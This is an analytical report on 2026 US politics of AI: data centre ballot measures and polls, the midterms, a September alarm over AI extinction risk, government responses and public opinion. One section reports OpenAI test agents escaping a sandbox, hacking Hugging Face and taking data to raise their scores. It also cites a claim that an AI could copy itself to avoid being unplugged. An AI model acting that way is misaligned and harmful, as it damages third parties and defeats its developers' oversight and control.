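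The result of 40 out of 41 is also less surprising than it looks. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, more than half of these were in Ohio, and nine had no legal force. The wide margins are harder to explain this way. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Trenton passed its limit with 80% of the vote and Perry passed its conditions on tax incentives with 87%.

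The votes will affect future projects more than current ones. WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written for developers and investors, explains that state law often protects approvals already given. It adds that limits on new centres reduce competition for existing ones, whose owners may be able to charge higher rents. Critics quoted there doubt that the popular 25-megawatt threshold has a clear technical basis.

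### What opponents object to

The article republished by TPM is by survey researchers who questioned a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in August 2026. They found that 65% opposed building data centres in their own community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. They then asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

- 28% mentioned harm to the environment
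- 15% mentioned their quality of life
- 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry
- 10% mentioned utility bills

In a sample of 1,000, chance could produce a gap of about three points between two of these lower figures, so the survey can't establish whether bills matter less than distrust of AI. People also answer open questions with whatever comes to mind first. Ohioans who spoke to WVXU put electricity costs near the top of their concerns.

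A New York Times and Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters in September had similar results. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 32% gave water or the environment as their biggest worry, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI. Opposition to data centres therefore overlaps somewhat with the street protests. One respondent to the August survey wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what PauseAI demands. But most opponents of a data centre object to the building itself. Many of them would accept one that ran silently on solar power and paid all its own costs, whatever AI models a company trained there.

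Americans' concern about AI's effects on the environment has risen quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, and the University of Chicago's energy institute surveyed 3,424 adults in July 2026. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53% were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 38% to 60%.

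This concern may be out of proportion. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that only about three in ten people in the same poll were as worried about meat production or air travel. Yet by most estimates, livestock accounts for more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and all data centres together for around 1% or less. Greater concern about data centres can be defended because they are growing much faster, but it would be harder to defend as a judgement about the damage they do now.

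Public opinion of data centres' environmental impact also worsened quickly. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults in July and August, and 54% called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Among rural residents, the share rose from 32% to 50%. The centres' actual effect on the environment cannot have changed that much in seven months, but the number of planned projects and the amount of news about them did.

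### Are the complaints about water and electricity exaggerated?

For the country as a whole, the complaint about water is. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. Americans withdraw around 320 billion gallons from rivers, lakes and wells every day, although much of that flows back. Data centres could use ten times as much as they did in 2023 and still need only about half a day's worth each year. (Power stations use further water to generate their electricity, roughly twelve times the direct amount.)

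A single data centre can greatly increase a small town's demand for water. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 500,000 gallons a day. At typical American rates of household use, that is enough for about 6,000 people, so a centre of that size would more than double the demand on a town of 5,000. This is consistent with the Cornell engineer Fengqi You's description of data centres' water use as "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". A New Mexico rancher who worries about his well therefore has a stronger case than someone in a wet city who thinks chatbots are using up the country's water.

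The electricity complaint is more complicated, because a new data centre can raise or lower household bills. A hypothetical grid with fixed costs of $100 million a year that sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data centre uses another 250 gigawatt-hours and the grid has power to spare, the same costs are spread over more sales and the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility must spend another $50 million a year on power stations and lines, and shares that cost among all its customers, the charge rises to 12 cents. If the data centre pays the extra $50 million itself, the charge for households still falls to 8 cents.

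Ryan Wiser and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. But supply has since become tight in PJM, the grid that serves Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states. PJM's independent market monitor attributed more than $9 billion of the cost of securing enough power stations for 2025–26 to data centres, and customers across the region share that cost. Data centres may use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, compared with about 4.4% in 2023, which would leave fewer grids with power to spare.

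One respondent to the August survey said that water and electricity prices had "more than doubled" since a data centre opened nearby. As a general claim, this is clearly exaggerated. The average US household's electricity price rose by roughly 30% between 2020 and 2025, about as much as other prices, partly because of fuel costs, storm damage and ageing lines. But households can end up paying for equipment built to serve a data centre. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted data centres to cover the cost of grid upgrades, which would address this problem.

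### "Not in my backyard"

People who object to a nearby development are often called "NIMBYs", from "not in my backyard". Strictly, a NIMBY wants the development to exist, and would benefit from it, but wants other people to live next to it. The label implies that stated worries about water or noise are a cover for selfishness, so it is a version of the hidden-motive charge.

Polls suggest that the label does not fit most opponents, because they oppose data centres elsewhere too. A New York Times and Siena poll found that 61% opposed building AI data centres anywhere in the US. When polls asked about people's own communities, opposition was 65% in the August survey, seven in ten in a Gallup poll in May, and 75% in a poll by the news site Heatmap. Taken at face value, these figures mean that between 4 and 14 percentage points of the local opposition comes from people who would accept a data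 centre somewhere else, which is at most about a fifth of local opponents. The polls used different questions and samples, so this is a rough estimate, but the true share would have to be far higher for the label to fit most opponents.

Research on older siting disputes reached similar conclusions. Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch geographer who studied opposition to wind farms, concluded in 2000 that true NIMBYs were rare, and that people cared more about the landscape and the fairness of the decision. Patrick Devine-Wright, a British researcher, argued in 2009 that much of what looks like selfishness is attachment to a place. Many complaints about data centres also concern fairness. WVXU heard that officials weren't open about projects, and a retired woman in Massachusetts told the Associated Press that decisions were being made "for the company, not for the community".

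Developers may not be able to buy residents' consent to a data centre. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Swiss villages whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes. When the residents were also offered money, support fell to a quarter, apparently because people began to see the arrangement as a bribe rather than a public duty. Hosting a data centre is not a public duty in the same sense, and residents might accept discounted electricity more readily than cash. But those who feel that officials negotiated in secret may still object if they are offered better terms.

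President Trump dismissed the opposition more crudely, saying that people who wanted to live in "squalor" and "crime-infested areas" should not have a data centre, and linking the critics with climate campaigners. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a column in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the backlash a "high-salience moral panic". Fears about data centres, unlike fear of extinction, can be checked against figures, which support the column only in part, mainly on national water use. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily warned against treating the objections as irrational, though he accepted that wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres.

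### Did data centres decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November and took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. Many had campaigned against data centres. According to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, candidates and their allies spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one.

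The polls seem to contradict each other about whether opposing data centres won any votes. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But in an NBC poll the month before, only 3% had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the factors that drove votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

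Most of this contradiction comes from the difference between the questions. A voter can call ten things a major factor but can name only one as the most important. Someone angry about an electricity bill will probably choose the cost of living, even if she blames a data centre for the bill. The 56% is therefore too high as a measure of how much data centres matter to voters, and the 1% and 3% are too low.

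The August survey's researchers argue that the issue helped the Democrats. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres anyway, so that gap proves little by itself, but the researchers say the link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The causation could still run the other way. Trump was the best-known champion of data centres, and voters who had turned against him for other reasons, such as prices or the war in Iran, might then have turned against data centres too. The survey also measured voting intentions in August, not actual votes.

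Some of the other evidence is weaker than it appears. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI, but this means little without knowing how many winning Republicans had similar records. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll published by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point lead on data centres among voters in battleground areas. That lead isn't distinctive, because Democrats led on almost every issue in 2026, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026). In September, likely voters in the New York Times and Siena poll trusted the two parties about equally on data centres, with Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%. Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertisements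 tended to do worse than those who didn't, though they may have been running in harder seats.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 3% of voters who put data centres first all voted on the issue, and one in five of them switched from Republican to Democrat. That would be 0.6% of voters, and it would move the margin between the parties by 1.2 points. A shift of that size could decide a very close race, but it can't account for a landslide.

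Data centres had a clearer effect on what candidates promised. Abbott had turned against them before he lost. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent took a stricter position and attacked him, and then he supported one. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winners in the governors' races called by then wanted tighter rules, and 12 wanted a ban or moratorium. When both candidates in a race promise to restrict data centres, the issue gives voters no reason to prefer either one, so the protesters' success in influencing candidates can keep the issue from showing up in the voting figures.

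## The warnings of September 2026 and the reply that they were a hoax

Two months before the midterms, the fear that AI could kill everyone became a national political issue, largely because of one post on X by a 27-year-old researcher. Within a week, President Trump was calling the fear a hoax. By early October, he had opened talks with China about AI and signed a safety accord with six technology companies.

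### July: a break-in and a staff letter

The hack of Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a part of its network that should have had no route to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*, the agents escaped through a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 agents in the attack.

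The attack ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were only trying to do well in a test. This fits the worry that a capable system could cause harm by pursuing a slightly wrong goal, though it gives little evidence about whether a future system would kill anyone.

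On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories wanted governments to provide a way to check that everybody has stopped, which the conditional pause lacks, but they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

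According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. The letter was therefore less of a staff revolt than it looked.

### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently less than two months of that at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* puts the post's views at more than 170 million.

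Coxon made a claim about what his colleagues believed, but he did not reveal a hidden accident or a secret document. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, supported his claim that evening, writing that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10% and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* reports that another member of his team, Joe Benton, announced on 11 September that he too had resigned.

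Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, while Coxon's decade ends around 2030. The two statements are compatible, but Hubinger gave no figure for the shorter period, and two or three worried researchers are too few to represent everyone who builds AI. Coxon's post is therefore good evidence that some people inside the companies are frightened, but much weaker evidence of when they expect a catastrophe.

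### Amodei's essay and Trump's reply

Trump first replied to Coxon that people would always be able to stop the machines. "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he told a reporter. Coxon told CBS News that unplugging an AI might not work, because it could already have copied itself to other computers. The July break-in gives both some support. OpenAI regained control of its agents, but people have to notice that something is wrong before they can use an off switch, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents.

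On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that building AI too fast "is reckless". He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check safety practices and investigate incidents during training as well as afterwards.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
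3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier and accepted the proposal on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen". On 14 September he published a series of posts calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he put this fear in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took a call from him on stage at a technology conference, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

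The only reason Trump gave to think that a takeover was impossible was the off switch. The comparison with climate change isn't a reason to think so, because scientists have measured the warming.

### Was the alarm organised?

Trump's allies made a more detailed case. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who still had influence there, had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's post, he and the other hosts of the All-In podcast suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the elections and to the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks thought the resignation was "orchestrated".

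Some of the evidence is easy to check. *Follow the Power*, from the blog amuse on X, points out that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Parker Thayer, an investigator at the Capital Research Center, found that three professional AI safety advocates had shared the post within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

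Some of these people have financial ties. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lists 2025 grants of $516,000 to Encode AI and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project. It also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, whose polls found majority support for California's SB 1047. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic that included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022.

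The critics are right that a well-funded network exists and that its members spread the post quickly. The 18 minutes also show that somebody had briefed the newspaper in advance, which is common when people want coverage. But when Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he said, "Not at all," and amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Coxon also accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, which would make him an odd choice of messenger for an investor hoping to profit from the company.

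The network cannot fully explain the post's success. Most of the network already existed in February, when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril" and drew far less attention. Fortune (2026) offers another explanation, that by September Coxon was addressing a public that already disliked the industry. Polls show that majorities turned against data centres only in February and March. The Hugging Face hack had also given people a recent example of AI agents escaping control. These explanations are compatible with the critics' account, because early support from well-connected people may help a post spread when the public is ready for its message.

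The word "psyop" adds a claim of deception. Organisations that argue in public for rules they have always wanted are campaigning, and both sides do that. One writer quoted in PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) suggested that China was involved, because it would like American data centres closed. He showed that China had a motive but not that it had done anything.

### Cartels and China

Critics also accused Amodei and Altman of wanting rules that keep out smaller rivals. The newsletter The Dossier called the plan a "cartel" whose compliance costs would shut out competitors, and complained that the outside evaluators belonged to the same San Francisco circle as the companies they would examine. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse". Trump was suspicious of the same proposals for nearly the opposite reason, asking why company heads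 would want rules that could cripple their own businesses.

Which of them is closer to the truth depends on the rules, as it did in 2023. Costly audits would favour the largest companies, while a limit on capabilities would hurt them most. Amodei's essay includes elements of both, so the cartel charge is a reasonable objection to only some versions of his plan.

The companies' own lobbying gives the charge some support. In July, other technology companies signed a letter defending open AI models, but Anthropic did not. As Willison recounts, Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but it also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Stopping it would protect Anthropic from cheap imitators as well as dangerous ones.

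In the autumn, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, the blogger thezvi, who shares the company's fears, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's proposal for regular audits. Anthropic appears to have been trying to keep its own burden light, but a weak law would do little to keep out small rivals.

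The objection about China is to the remedy, so it would matter even if everybody at Anthropic were selfless. The Dossier called the plan "unilateral disarmament". That misdescribes "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories wanted an international effort because no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. It is a fairer criticism of Amodei's essay, because companies in democratic countries could take his first two steps without China. If his third step failed, they would be slowing down while Chinese companies caught up. Senators at a hearing on rogue AI that autumn disagreed about how likely this was. One thought the Chinese government would never let agents operate uncontrolled, while another said China was not concerned with human life.

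### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and an independent expert then warns about it. If experts like her would give this warning half the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 36%:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the expert depends on donors who fear the danger, so she would give the warning 90% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Her warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%:

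(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If her motive would lead her to give the same warning whatever the facts, the warning is worthless as evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if she is more likely to warn when there is no danger. So finding out who paid for Coxon's scholarship is a good reason to trust him less, but not a reason to think AI is safer than one thought before he posted.

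Self-interest is also a reason to discount the claims of those who call the alarm a hoax. Huang, who dismissed it as "made up", sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown.

Some defenders of the warnings think they can rule out a commercial motive altogether. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi argues that companies using talk of extinction as marketing would not discourage their staff from discussing it, and that the most worried employees would not have to resign to speak. Hubinger fits this argument poorly, because he gave his estimate while running a team at Anthropic and still worked there afterwards.

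### A study of the backlash

Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that had attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared. Some posts called effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law could serve in place of new regulation.

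All nine were old, and all became much more frequent straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, the All-In podcast, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future, a network that had spent money against Alex Bores. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think the fears are industry hype. He concluded that the accusation of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

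Johnston is not neutral, because he belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns as a watchdog over AI companies. He accepts that the safety side also has many well-funded groups.

The study also can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties, because Johnston chose accounts for promoting the backlash. It can show that such people were prominent in the backlash. Shared themes and good timing don't prove coordination either. A post with over 170 million views gives everyone who disagrees a reason to reply in the same week, and if critics have only nine arguments to choose from, two with no contact will pick the same one at least one time in nine. Thayer's list of early reposts has the same weakness, since people who work on AI safety follow one another and react to the same news.

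Identical wording would be better evidence, because strangers rarely write the same sentence. In January, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Proof of payment is better still. In May, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The agencies' client was Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future.

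Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before the firebombing of Altman's home, "John Doomer" had posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. If the connection is right, some of the violent language that critics blamed on the safety movement came from an account tied to the movement's opponents. This does not show that anyone paid for the September posts.

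### What the government did meanwhile

While Trump was calling the danger a hoax, his administration was taking precautions against some of it. In June, before Coxon resigned, Trump had ordered a framework for government oversight of the release of the most advanced models, after Anthropic told officials about its model Mythos. The Los Angeles Times' industry source described most of the administration as "accelerationist" but named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the officials most worried about AI.

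| Date in 2026 | Measure | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| June | Framework for testing advanced models before release | Unclear, because the text is classified |
| 25 September | AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
| 29 September | White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence | No new duties |
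| 5 November | Justice Department task force | No new duties |
| 16 November | Rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad | Yes, but it is about exports |

Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises what is known of the testing framework. Open-weight models are exempt, and officials reportedly encourage companies to hand over other models only when they are nearly ready for release. The July break-in happened during a company's internal testing, so a check just before release could have come too late to prevent it.

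The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises resemble the first step in Amodei's essay, but nobody can sue a company for breaking them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It may have been a sincere first step or a way to make a law seem unnecessary, and its text does not show which.

Clayton's task force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department's unit has a narrower purpose. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the unit's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might misuse American AI, a list that does not include an AI that escapes from its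 developer.

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The US AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, has been renamed twice and no longer has "safety" in its name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes.

Regulators and courts could do more under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacking incidents, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and a legal campaign group had sued the company over the Hugging Face hack.

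Congress had done little by the midterms. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported in mid-September that the chance of a law before the vote was almost gone. After the Democrats' victory, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and help investigate accidents. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own powers.

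Congress had made the most progress on electricity and China. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Neither measure would require AI developers to test their models for dangerous behaviour. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) found that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, which left binding safety duties to states such as California.

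Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to make it stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and would override state laws only where those laws were weaker. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

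Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill could then be vetoed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, an override would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Obernolte, the Republican who had written the original with Trahan, had not yet agreed to her changes.

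## What the public thinks about AI risk, and what changes it

Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years when Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Their figures are easy to misuse, because a change in wording can alter the answers more than a year of news does. In May 2023, 61% believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In October 2026, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. This doesn't necessarily mean that fear fell by half, because a person can think that something "could" happen without thinking the risk is high, and civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. Finding a trend requires comparing answers to the same question.

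### Concern since 2022

Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the question had a longer introduction in 2021, so a strict comparison starts in December 2022. This table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with the age groups from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

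| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The whole rise came in the first eight months, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two open letters of 2023 also appeared in those months and may have contributed. The total hardly moved over the next three years. Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Both changes are too large to put down to chance.

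The measured rise in public concern about AI depends heavily on the starting year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Because that comparison starts in 2025, part of the rise may be a recovery from the same dip that Gallup recorded.

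Fear for jobs has grown more steadily. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year.

There is less evidence about public views on the speed of AI development. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held that view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and YouGov (2026) reports 65% in another poll at the turn of June. Differences in wording or in who responded are more plausible explanations for the gap than a change in opinion within a few weeks.

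### Where opinion stood in autumn 2026

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports on a poll that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published on 21 October. In the poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The critics felt more strongly, as 17% of all respondents chose "extremely bad" and 2% chose "extremely good". Among people under 30, 65% called it bad, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

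Many of the 57% may hold this view only weakly. Almost everybody picked a side in the October poll, but half of respondents did not in a poll Ipsos had also run for Reuters in September. In that poll, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one.

Of the October respondents, 73% also saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computers, 65% that many jobs would be lost, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 33% that humans would go extinct. The much lower figure for extinction fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. But it doesn't show how likely these people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might well call that a high risk, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance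 of crashing.

In an AP-NORC poll the same autumn, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 27% said the speed was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 Americans in October, and 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

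The parties differed on all of these questions, though by varying amounts:

| Opinion in autumn 2026 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society (ABC News) | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC News) | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | about 75% | – | about 50% |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (USC) | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |

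CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in mid-September thought AI development should stop completely, which is what Stop AI wants. Most wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Those wishes conflict unless China slows down too, a problem the conditional pause is meant to solve. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

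In the USC survey, 71% of respondents did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, but 59% said the same of the national government, which would have to regulate them.

### Other countries, including China

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, they were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 2026). Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited than most. Ipsos attributes American pessimism to distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". This explanation may be right, but Ipsos did not test it in the survey, and it would also have to hold for Canada and Australia.

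In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied independently and at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

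Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). This gap understates the preference, because in about half the pairs both proposals had the same aim and respondents had to decide on other grounds. If the two aims were equally common, people chose safety about 62% of the time when the proposals differed on it (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.56). That is a clear majority, but nearly two in five chose innovation. The proposals concerned things like surveillance and job losses, so the result is weak evidence of how people view extinction risk.

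In China the preference for safety was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. But Chinese respondents' support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries, so this result doesn't show that they are indifferent to the risks. They may also have been wary of contradicting government policy.

The results are less encouraging for campaigners who want a treaty. In five of the countries, people preferred international rules to national ones. But a treaty would most need the agreement of China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

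### Worry and attention

Pollsters distinguish what someone thinks about an issue (their attitude) from how much it matters to them compared with other issues (its salience). People can think a problem is serious without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters at the turn of June in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

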